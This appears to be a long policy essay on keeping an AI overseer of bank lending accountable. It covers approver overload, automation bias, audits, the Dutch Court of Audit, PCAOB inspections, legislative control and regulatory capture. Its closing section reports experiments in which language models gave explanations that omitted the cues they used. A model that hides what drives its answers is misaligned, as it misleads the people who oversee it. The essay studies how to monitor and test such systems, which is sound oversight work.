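Suppose the regulator in the lending example assigns ten approvers to the overseer's flags, and each has 120 hours a month to review them. Together they have 1,200 hours for 50,750 flags, or about 1.4 minutes per flag. If a proper reading takes half an hour, they can read 2,400 files, fewer than one in twenty. If chosen at random, those files would contain about 38 of the 800 unlawful decisions that the overseer flagged.

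The other 48,350 flags would get nominal approval or none. If the approvers uphold them unread, banks will face action over about 47,600 lawful decisions. If they dismiss them unread, about 760 unlawful refusals that the overseer flagged will stand.

The approvers could do better by sorting the flags first. A one-minute look at each would take about 846 hours and leave enough time to read about 700 files properly. If a minute were enough for staff to include 500 of the unlawful decisions in those 700, sorting would be far better than reading at random. The regulator would need evidence that its staff can do this, since the scheme depends almost entirely on how well they can judge a file in one minute.

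The example also shows that approvers' incentives can be poorly suited to the task. Only 1.6% of the flags are right, so an approver who dismisses every flag without reading it will be right more than 98% of the time. Mills warns firms that human oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. Approvers in this example could have all three problems and still appear highly accurate.

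### Whether people correct machine advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends, or to overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though the information they needed to catch an error was in front of them. Those studies are decades old, and flying a plane is very different from reviewing a loan file, but later research on algorithms found similar problems.

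*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Green concluded from the evidence available then that people could not perform the oversight the policies expected of them. He also argued that the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that any human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

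*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to improve on both when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This could be a problem for a regulator that buys an AI overseer because it reads files better than the staff who will approve its flags. However, matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, and an approver who makes some decisions worse can still be worth having if they stop the most harmful ones.

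A large experiment for the European Commission resembled the lending example. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers showed that they needed guidance on when to override the AI. More time per file would not have given them the knowledge or the incentive they lacked.

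Training does not reliably solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI and critically evaluating its output. One group received sound advice from a language model on six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The trial was small, and most real systems would make errors in fewer than half the cases. But such frequent errors should, if anything, make a reviewer more suspicious.

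These experiments mostly concern people who follow bad advice. An approver in the lending example would soon learn that most flags are wrong and might start dismissing them by habit. Automation bias is more likely to affect the review of unflagged files, where the overseer is right 99.98% of the time. If the regulator asked its staff to double-check a few hundred of those files, they would have good reason to expect no errors and might read less carefully.

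### Blame without control

A nominal approver can make accountability worse by drawing blame away from those who had control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can take the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails. One of its cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly in manual control, stalled the plane. Much of the public blame fell on them, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

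In the lending example, each approver receives 5,075 flags a month and has time to read 240 of them properly. Suppose one approver upholds a false alarm after looking at it for a minute, the bank sues, and the agency head cites the approver's signature. The approver did not choose the vendor, set the threshold or decide how many colleagues to hire. Disciplining them would satisfy a demand for consequences, but the next approver would have the same caseload and so would do the same thing.

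Gaube and colleagues call this an "illusion of human control", in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency. They also distinguish correcting single outputs from *systemic oversight*, which involves monitoring how the AI performs over many cases and being able to retrain it or redesign the work around it. An approver who dismisses a false alarm corrects one output, but only someone with systemic authority can reduce the other 49,950 false alarms. A forum that wants to know why there are so many should therefore question that person.

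Approvers should still take the blame in some cases. An approver with ten flags a day, good training and a manager who supports refusals cannot blame workload, training or management for signing a file unread. A forum can judge this fairly only if it knows the approver's working conditions, which a signature does not record.

### Approvers who no longer practise

People learn to judge loan files by reading them, and an AI overseer takes over most of the reading. As the AI gets better, its supervisors get less practice and become less able to notice when it is wrong, which the World Economic Forum piece calls the "oversight paradox".

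Some of the best evidence for such a loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients might explain part of the fall. However, the doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months.

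Approvers can lose skill without making the overall results worse. Suppose an improved overseer raises 10,000 false alarms a month instead of 50,000, while the share that approvers catch falls from 50% to 20%. They then let through 8,000 instead of 25,000, so banks are better off. The danger comes when the overseer gets worse without warning, for instance after a faulty update, because the regulator then most needs the approvers' skill. If false alarms rose back to 50,000, the approvers would let through 40,000, compared with 25,000 before they lost skill.

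The obvious remedy is regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. If each approver spent 12 of their 120 hours on this, the team could read 240 files a month unaided. The practice has to use past violations or invented ones, because 240 ordinary unflagged files would have only about a 5% chance of including an unlawful one, and approvers would learn little about what a violation looks like. The glossary in the Mills Review includes "cognitive erosion", a loss of knowledge and judgement from sustained reliance on AI. Its Recommendation 6 calls for significant training, mainly in AI literacy and in supervisory and technical skills, but does not mention practice without the tools.

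### What a signature is worth

Defenders of human approval can accept most of this evidence and still want a person to sign off. They argue that somebody must be legally responsible, and that a named approver gives a court somewhere to start even if that person seldom corrects the machine. Mills notes that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Without a named human, the problem of many hands would return.

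This is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but it doesn't show that the person must approve individual files. The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally responsible for parts of a financial firm. A manager can answer for thousands of decisions they never saw, and is judged on whether they took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. No firm that responded to the Review wanted this model changed, although Mills expects reasonable steps to become harder to demonstrate as systems grow more autonomous. A regulator could likewise make one senior official answer for its overseer. Unlike the ten approvers, that official would have the power to change the threshold and the staffing.

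Signatures on individual files are worth adding if the approvers can be made effective. Defenders propose to do this by publishing how often approvers override the machine, testing them with planted cases and giving them fewer files.

An *override rate* is the share of recommendations that approvers reject. In the lending example, careful approvers would reject about 98% of the flags. If they rejected only 10%, they would have upheld at least 44,875 false alarms, and a forum would need no further evidence that approval was nominal. But a high rate is weak evidence of careful review, because approvers who rejected 98.4% of the flags at random would keep only about 13 of the 800 correct ones. A second reader could tell the difference by rereading 300 rejected flags, which would take 150 hours. That reader would find about five unlawful decisions on average if the rejections were random, and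 about one if the approvers had recognised 80% of the unlawful decisions. Without such rereading, a published target would mostly lead approvers to match the target rate.

Planted cases measure the approvers more directly, as known-answer tests do the overseer. The regulator could add 250 invented unlawful decisions to the flags each month, or 25 per approver. If an approver caught 80% of them, that score would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points after one month and 5 after a year. Managers should therefore not discipline anyone over a single month's score. Reading the planted files properly would take the team 125 hours, about one approver's monthly allowance.

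The tests can also help show which part of effective approval is missing. If approvers catch many more violations when they have half an hour per file, they need more time, but if they do no better, they probably need training or clearer rules. Planted cases do not show whether approvers have the authority to refuse, because a manager may accept every refusal on a test and reverse the inconvenient ones on real files. To find that out, an auditor would have to check what happened to a sample of real refusals.

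Smaller caseloads would probably help most, but they either cost money or let more violations go unflagged. At half an hour per flag, the regulator would need about 210 approvers instead of ten, with 120 hours each. It could instead raise the overseer's threshold for flagging so that, for example, the overseer flagged 400 unlawful decisions and 2,000 lawful ones. The ten approvers could then read all 2,400 files properly and might find nearly all 400 violations, compared with 38 when they picked files at random from the longer list. Approval would be effective for every flag. But the overseer would miss 600 unlawful decisions a month instead of 200, and no approver would see them. The official who raised the threshold should have to sign for that decision, with the expected number of misses written beside the signature.

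## What public auditors can establish about an AI overseer

The number of misses that an official signs for may be wrong, so an auditor outside the regulator has to check it. An *audit* is a check against stated criteria by someone who is independent of the people responsible and reports to a third party. A vendor that tests its own overseer isn't independent, and a consultant who reports only to the regulator doesn't report to a third party. The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI was more an investigation than an audit, because it set out to learn what the agents had done and did not measure OpenAI against a standard.

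Without criteria, an auditor can report that the overseer misses 20% of unlawful loan decisions but cannot call this a failure. Someone has to set a maximum miss rate first, and the Mills Review's plan for the FCA's agents doesn't propose one. An auditor who is given no criteria has to write them, and the people under audit can then dispute them.

### Results and controls

In an *audit of results*, auditors redo a sample of the work. In the lending example, lawyers from the audit office could take some of the flags that the regulator's staff dismissed, read the files without seeing the staff's reasons, and count how many of the loan decisions were unlawful.

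An *audit of controls* examines how an organisation checks its own work. Suppose the regulator's rules require a known-answer test after every update to the overseer. If the vendor supplied 12 updates last year, the audit office could ask for 12 test reports, each with a score and the name of the person who accepted it.

The regulator could pass either audit and fail the other. It could pass the audit of controls by producing all 12 reports, even if the test cases were too easy to reveal a real miss rate of 50%. Or it could pass the audit of results by luck, if the overseer performed well in a year when nobody tested it and the regulator would not have noticed a decline. An audit of results covers only the months the auditor sampled. Good controls give some reason for confidence about the next month, even though the vendor may have changed the model by then.

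Financial auditors combine the two kinds of evidence with a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

*Inherent risk* is the chance that a serious error arises. *Control risk* is the chance that the organisation's own checks miss it, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's testing also misses it.

Suppose the audit office would consider it serious if staff were wrong about 1% of the flags they dismissed. That would mean about 500 unlawful decisions a month, more than half of those the overseer caught. The office wants at most a 5% chance of overlooking such a problem and sets the inherent risk at 50%. If it does not rely on the regulator's own checks, its detection risk can be at most 10%, so it has to read about 230 dismissed files. If it believes those checks would catch four problems in five, it can accept a detection risk of 50% and read only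 69.

Auditors rely on controls mainly for that saving, which is justified only if they have judged the controls correctly. If the regulator's checks catch nothing, an audit of 69 files has a 25% chance of missing the problem.

### What makes an audit office independent

A *supreme audit institution* is a state's independent public auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the UK National Audit Office. Their international organisation, INTOSAI, says in its *Lima Declaration of Guidelines on Auditing Precepts* (1977) that it is "indispensable" for each country to have such an institution "whose independence is guaranteed by law".

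The Mexico Declaration of 2007 set out eight principles for the independence of supreme audit institutions. *INTOSAI publications related to SAI Independence*, a guide from INTOSAI's development arm, IDI, lists them. The first is a legal framework that applies in practice, and the second is security of tenure and legal immunity for the institutions' heads. Others cover unrestricted access to information, financial autonomy, and the freedom to decide what to publish and when.

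Each of these protections would matter in an audit of an AI overseer. The head of the GAO serves a single 15-year term and so can outlast the officials who bought a system. An audit office also needs its own budget, because a minister who controlled its funding could stop an expensive test, such as reading 14,000 unflagged files, without forbidding it. Access to records lets the office choose its own sample, and the right to publish prevents the regulator from suppressing the result.

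Not every audit office has these protections. The UN General Assembly has encouraged states to apply both declarations, but only "in a manner consistent with their national institutional structures", which leaves governments wide discretion. *Making SAI independence a reality*, a paper from PASAI, the association of Pacific audit offices, found that many Commonwealth audit offices still fell well short of the Mexico standard.

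Audit offices also have auditors. Foreign audit offices have reviewed the GAO's work, and a private firm audits its accounts. In the UK, a commission of MPs examines the National Audit Office's budget and appoints its external auditor, and the office in turn reports to Parliament. But an audit of an office's accounts doesn't show whether its staff can test software, and peer reviewers may not have that skill themselves.

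An audit office can also lose some independence if it plants the monthly test cases for the overseer and later audits the regulator's controls, because it will be judging its own tests. Auditors call this a *self-review threat*. The office could have one team write the tests and another audit them, or ask a foreign audit office to do the audit.

### The Dutch audits of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has examined government algorithms since 2021. In its first report, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), it concluded that the algorithms it audited "were not black boxes", and it warned that the government could become dependent on outside suppliers. The finding about black boxes does not apply to large language models, whose verdicts are much harder to trace.

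The government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so for its next audit the Court developed its own framework in consultation with government organisations. It then chose nine algorithms in current use, based on their effect on citizens and the risk of irresponsible use, and to cover a variety of fields and types. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Those three decide whether drivers are medically fit, match traffic fines to number plates, and check benefit payments, according to the Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

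Most of the faults were in controls. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias, though this doesn't show that the forecasts were biased. Two organisations had outsourced developing and managing their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photo quality correctly. A financial regulator that buys an AI overseer and has no tests of its own would be equally unable to verify the overseer's judgments.

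The Netherlands Court of Audit cannot order anyone to fix what it finds. The minister responsible for digitisation immediately promised action, but the Court called the response of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. In 2023 the Court reported that 71% of the recommendations across all its work had led a minister or state secretary to act.

An auditor also has to know that a system exists. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using or had used. Only 5% of these systems were in the public register. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half the systems against the opportunities. The Court also found that they had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. A regulator might therefore keep its AI overseer off an auditor's list by describing it as a mere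 aid to staff.

Two audits from 2026 come closer to examining oversight. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer)'s *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) covers the checks that customs officers make on strategic goods passing through the Netherlands. The Court wanted customs to improve the algorithm it uses for these checks. It also found it hard to establish how far the checks prevent misuse of the goods in other countries, and rated the policy as only moderate. Shipments that the checks fail to stop go unreported, as do the problems an AI overseer misses.

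The other audit concerned iTrechter, a police system that uses profiles. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) contains the answers to written questions about it that a parliamentary committee sent the Court in June. The police had given objective grounds for the characteristics in the profiles that the Court examined, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. But they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination and had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. For about half the profiles, they had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data they used. Some of the software was so old that the police could not always show that it was secure.

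None of these Dutch audits examined an AI that monitors other AI systems. The nearest case is the customs algorithm, which monitors goods. In 2021 the GAO published a framework of questions for auditors to ask about an AI system's governance, data, performance and monitoring. For a 2024 report, the UK National Audit Office surveyed government bodies about their use of AI. An auditor could put many of the GAO's questions to the operators of an AI overseer, but would still have to test the overseer itself.

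### The chain of checks behind company accounts

Financial audit has the most developed chain of checkers. An audit firm checks a listed US company's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audit firm, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB, and Congress oversees the SEC. The audit office in the lending example does roughly the PCAOB's job, since it inspects the checker and leaves the banks to the regulator.

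Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the energy company Enron, which had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen had earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for other work, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Audit firms at that time reviewed one another, and Deloitte completed a favourable review of Andersen within weeks of the bankruptcy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 transferred inspections of listed companies' auditors to the PCAOB.

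The PCAOB inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and the law requires it to publish a report on each inspection. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) explains that the most widely used measure of inspection results is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, and noted that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are materially wrong. Similarly, an approver who upholds a flag on a loan decision without reading the file has done the job badly, even if the decision turns out to be unlawful.

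The results for the four largest firms have improved rapidly:

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency | Ernst & Young alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, did much worse, with rates of 34% and 33% in 2025 (Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). In the UK, 79% of 116 inspected audits needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before (CPIA, *Audit quality remains strong in 2026*, 2026). Internationally, the number of listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022, although findings have generally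 declined since 2014 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*).

It is unclear whether the Big Four really improved so much in a year. According to a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, random variation would produce a fall from 20% to 8% about once in 14,000 times, and earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The PCAOB published a study of why results improved in 2024, but none for the larger improvement in 2025. In the meantime, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. The law firm King & Spalding was telling audit firms that there had never been a better time to challenge findings.

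Audit firms have two chances, both confidential, to contest a PCAOB report before it comes out. A firm has 30 days to ask the PCAOB to change the draft, and another 30 days after the final version is approved to ask the SEC for a review. The PCAOB dated two of the four reports 21 May, one 12 June and one 22 July, and the author takes the different dates as a hint that some firms got findings removed. The author thinks this is more likely to have happened at the PCAOB than at the SEC, because the PCAOB normally publishes a redacted report while an SEC review is pending, and none appeared. The author admits that this is speculation.

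The rate could also fall without any leniency if inspectors changed which audits they selected. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which presents the audit profession's case, points out that inspectors choose particular audits and areas of risk, so the results may not be representative or comparable from year to year. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton do not show whether inspectors were lenient, because they are consistent with either real progress at the Big Four or favouritism towards the most powerful firms.

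A fall in the number of findings is therefore hard to interpret unless outsiders know that the inspector has stayed equally strict. The PCAOB could test this by giving its inspectors some audits that earlier inspectors had judged, without telling them which. A public auditor of an AI overseer could do the same with old loan files. It could also publish its draft findings beside the final ones, with a reason for each change. In the PCAOB's case, the companies' audit committees can ask their auditors what changed between the draft and final reports. Congress can also hold hearings. The author thinks the confidentiality rules would probably not prevent them, though no court has decided the point.

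Independence and accountability can also conflict in this chain. In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be able to remove PCAOB members without showing cause. This made the board more answerable to the SEC and less able to resist if the SEC wants gentler inspections.

### Audit firms and their own AI tools

Audit firms now use AI in their own work, so their regulators have had to ask how the firms check it. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the UK's regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, looked at how the six largest firms approve and monitor automated tools for assessing risks and gathering audit evidence. Some of these tools use AI. All six firms tested tools before releasing them, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. When they did monitor a tool, they mostly tracked how many teams used it, typically for licensing purposes.

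The firms' other checks were also limited. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the form that approved it. Most retested a tool only when it changed, and they generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice the change. One firm required a new approval at least every three years. The FRC collected most of this evidence in 2024, so the firms may have improved since. A regulator could easily make the same mistake with an AI overseer, by reporting to parliament that the overseer read 12 million files in a year without knowing how many violations it missed.

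In March 2026 the FRC issued what it described as the first guidance on generative and agentic AI from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). Under this guidance, a firm approves a tool for a particular use, not in general (*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, 2026). The FRC suggests testing the tool on ordinary cases, on unusual and varied ones, and on cases that probe its known weaknesses. Firms usually cannot get a model's training data, so testing the tool's output matters more than it would for simpler software.

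The guidance leaves the amount of testing and the acceptable number of errors to the firm's judgment. It also suggests having one language model review another's work, or even the same model review its own with a different prompt. Leading models often make the same mistakes, so a firm should measure what such a review catches before relying on it.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, published in July, reports that some firms have begun using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the results, although inspectors saw little of this in the past year. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor these tools, and that review may produce measurements.

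### Michael Power's objection

The British accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing tends to drift away from the work it is supposed to check. As audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, auditors often could not judge the quality of treatment or teaching, so they checked the organisation's system for managing quality, which Power called the "control of control". Organisations learned to produce the records auditors wanted, either by keeping records that had little to do with the real work or by changing the work to suit what auditors could measure. The usual response to an audit that failed to prevent a scandal was to audit more.

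The police could answer one of the Court's criticisms of iTrechter by writing the missing justifications, without changing any profiles. AI makes this kind of compliance easier. People once had to spend time writing such documents, but an AI overseer could produce a fluent justification for each of a million loan decisions, whether or not the justification reflected how it reached its verdict.

Auditors reply that they cannot redo everything, and that only good systems can improve the work nobody samples. The FRC has put more weight on firms' quality systems since March 2026. It argues that reviewing finished audits does not by itself produce quality, but it still inspects individual audits for direct evidence of whether the systems work. Some gaps in documentation are also real weaknesses. If an agency does not know who has access to its algorithm, anyone with access could tamper with it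 unnoticed.

The FRC's findings support both sides. Most of the largest firms are strengthening their quality systems, but the FRC reports that this has not yet always led to consistently good audits. An auditor who had looked only at the systems would have reported progress and missed the problem, as Power would predict. The FRC found the problem because it also inspected the audits. The auditors' reply is convincing only if they keep testing results. They have less excuse to stop when the checker is software, because they can easily test it again.

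### What the auditor would need

To test an AI overseer's results, the auditor needs the same software that produced them. The regulator should keep every version it uses, along with the instructions, settings and threshold, and a record of when each version was in use. This may be difficult if the vendor runs the model on its own computers and withdraws old versions. An audit of last year's loan decisions would then test a different version from the one that made them.

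The auditor also needs logs that show, for each loan decision, the file as the overseer received it, which version of the overseer reviewed it, the verdict, and what staff did next. If the overseer scores each file, the logs should also include the score and whether it crossed the threshold. The auditor could then see how many files fell just short, and estimate what a lower threshold would have caught and how many false alarms it would have added.

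The auditor can use the saved version and the logs to rerun old cases without anyone having to read a loan file. Suppose the vendor secretly sends 5% of the files to a cheaper model, which gives a different verdict on a tenth of them. 0.5% of the logged verdicts will then differ from those of the approved version. If the audit office reruns 1,000 random files, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one mismatch.

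However, language models do not always give the same answer twice. If the approved version gives a different answer on 0.2% of files when rerun, 1,000 reruns will produce about two mismatches if the vendor is honest and seven if it is cheating, a difference that could be due to chance. With 10,000 reruns, the difference is clear, at about 20 mismatches versus 70. The auditor therefore needs a right to rerun cases in bulk on computers that the vendor does not control. Reruns can show that the regulator got the software it approved, but the auditor still needs known-answer tests and human readers to find out whether the verdicts are right.

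Finally, the auditor needs access to the vendor. An audit office's legal powers may cover the regulator but not a private company that sells to it, so the regulator's purchase contract should give the auditor the right to see the vendor's own test results and record of updates, and to interview its engineers. After its 2022 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit recommended that ministers document their agreements with suppliers and monitor compliance continuously. A vendor with trade secrets could show them to the auditor in private, as long as the auditor remains free to publish its conclusions. If the audit office lacks the staff to use this access, it could hire outside specialists or, if governments adopt such a scheme, licensed private verifiers. It would have to check that they do not also work for the vendor or the banks.

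## How expert agencies are kept answerable

An audit office can report that an AI overseer misses too many unlawful loan decisions, but it usually cannot order the regulator to act. Legislatures and courts can, though they tend to understand the software even less than the auditors do. They have had the same difficulty overseeing human experts for more than a century.

### Why legislatures delegate

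In August 1871 a locomotive ran into a stationary train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 passengers. An investigation found that the railway company had broken no law. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) uses the crash to show why governments turned to specialists. Judges could award damages after an accident, but neither they nor legislators knew enough about railways to regulate them or work out fair freight rates. Massachusetts had set up a commission of railway experts in 1869, and Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887.

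The experts then knew more than the people they answered to. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Government needs expertise to deal with technical problems, but that expertise makes its decisions hard for courts, legislators and voters to follow. A century after the ICC began work, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during the Supreme Court's deliberations on an air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

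US law developed most of its tools for controlling agencies in disputes over the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). One is the statutory limit on an agency's powers. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly given the ICC power to set future rates, so the ICC had to stop setting them until Congress granted that power in 1906. By 1913 courts were also checking that the ICC had held a proper hearing and had enough evidence in its written record, though they would not redo its economic analysis. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 extended this approach to federal agencies generally. An agency making a rule normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain the result, and a court can strike the rule down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

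Politicians also control an agency's budget and choose its leaders. In June 2026 the Supreme Court increased the president's power over agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal.

With these tools a generalist can check an expert's work without repeating it. A judge who cannot tell whether a pollution model is right can still tell whether the agency answered a serious objection to it. But these procedures are slow. Caputo gives the example of the US limit on fine particles in the air. A recent change to that one number took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

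### Police patrols and fire alarms

A legislature has to find out that something has gone wrong before it can use any of these tools. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways to find out. In a *police patrol* system, legislators look for problems themselves, for instance by holding hearings or inspecting a sample of an agency's work. In a *fire alarm* system, they give citizens and firms the right to get information, complain and sue, and step in when someone complains or sues.

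Scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did so little patrolling, or looking for problems at agencies itself. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress sensibly preferred alarms, which meant relying on others to complain. They argued that patrols waste time on conduct that bothers nobody. With alarms, the people who complain do much of the detection, and legislators get credit for helping them.

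The main objection to relying on complaints is that somebody must notice the harm and be able to complain, and applicants can seldom do both when the overseer misses a violation. Somebody also has to act on the complaint. When Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate home care, patients saw that it was making mistakes, but officials and the system's designers insisted that it worked as intended. Nothing changed until legal aid lawyers sued, according to Michael Karanicolas's *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure.

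McCubbins and Schwartz's argument for relying on alarms assumes that patrols take a lot of effort, but known-answer tests make an AI overseer easy to patrol. Their argument is therefore weaker than it was in 1984, at least for violations that testers know how to invent. Alarms are still needed for problems no tester has thought of, like the ones the Arkansas patients noticed.

### Procedure as a means of control

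In 1987 McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators also control agencies through the procedures they impose in advance. Punishing an agency afterwards takes effort, and by then the decision may be hard to reverse. Legislators cannot foresee every decision a law will require, but they know whom they want it to help. They can therefore make the agency announce its plans early, consult particular groups or prove certain facts before it acts. The early announcement gives the law's supporters time to object, and the other requirements "stack the deck" in their favour. The procedures keep working as circumstances change, without new instructions from the legislature.

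In the lending example, parliament could require the regulator, before raising the overseer's threshold, to consult consumer groups and show from test results that misses will not increase. A regulator that wanted to please the banks would then have to publish any test results that counted against its plan.

The main objection is that the real decision may happen elsewhere, because the regulator could settle the threshold with the banks in private before holding the consultation. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) describes the publicly visible processes as largely formalities.

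In *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, Colin McCubbins, an engineer at Google, argues that AI weakens the legislature's procedural control over agencies. Requiring officials to explain their decisions works partly because they have intentions to reveal and sanctions to fear, which an algorithm does not. Even full access to an algorithm's code may not explain a result, so overseers may only be able to keep the system or scrap it. McCubbins would instead build the legislature's rules into the standard computing systems around the algorithm that control what data it uses and how new versions enter service.

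The regulator's computers could, for example, block any version of the overseer that has no recorded test score. That would work better than a written rule, because a busy team could not forget it. But whoever writes the block will probably be able to override it, so the audit office would need a record of every override.

### How an AI overseer could be captured

*Capture* occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry tends to get the regulation it wants, because a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake.

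Suppose the banks ask for the higher threshold described earlier, which would cut false alarms from 49,950 to 2,000 a month and raise misses from 200 to 600. If each false alarm costs a bank 20 to answer and each unlawful refusal costs the applicant 5,000, the banks would save about 960,000 a month, but 400 more applicants would lose a total of 2 million, so the change would do more harm than good. If there are 20 banks, each would gain about 48,000 a month and could easily pay a lawyer to argue for the change. The 400 applicants could not argue against it because nobody yet knows who they will be.

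An AI overseer can also be captured through its suppliers. Caputo warns that vendors may cite trade secrets to resist audits, and may design their products so that leaving is expensive. The more it would cost to replace the overseer, the more of the regulator's demands the vendor can refuse before switching becomes worthwhile. Karanicolas reports an argument by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron that if contractors' software does an agency's enforcement work, Congress might as well hire the contractors directly. Caputo's remedies include contractual audit rights, systems that the agency can move to another supplier, and staff who can evaluate the software. For core functions, he suggests that governments may need to build their own systems. The staff seem most urgent, because a regulator can make little use of audit rights without them.

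The overseer also gets information from the industry it oversees. The banks write the files it reads and can influence what it learns from its mistakes. Karanicolas describes a similar problem with software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A wrong recommendation to release comes to light when the defendant commits another crime, but nobody finds out about a wrong recommendation to detain, so the feedback makes the system harsher.

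In the lending example, the feedback would gradually make the overseer more lenient towards the banks without anyone intending it. Suppose the banks get 5,000 false alarms overturned each month, while applicants prove five misses. If the vendor retrains the overseer on these corrections, those that push it towards passing files will outnumber those that push it towards flagging them by a thousand to one. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the training cases itself, including enough known violations, and by testing the overseer on the same planted cases after each retraining to see whether the miss rate has risen.

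### Reasons that may not be the real ones

A US agency must defend a decision in court on the grounds it gave when it acted. The Supreme Court established this rule in *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943, and it bars government lawyers from relying on a better reason they thought of later. The rule works best if the agency's stated reasons are the ones that led to its decision. Caputo cites psychological research showing that people already have trouble with this, because they often cannot say what influenced their judgment.

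Language models can also give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards option A on new questions, and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only 25% of the time. The models in both experiments are now old, but a regulator should test its own overseer before assuming that it does better.

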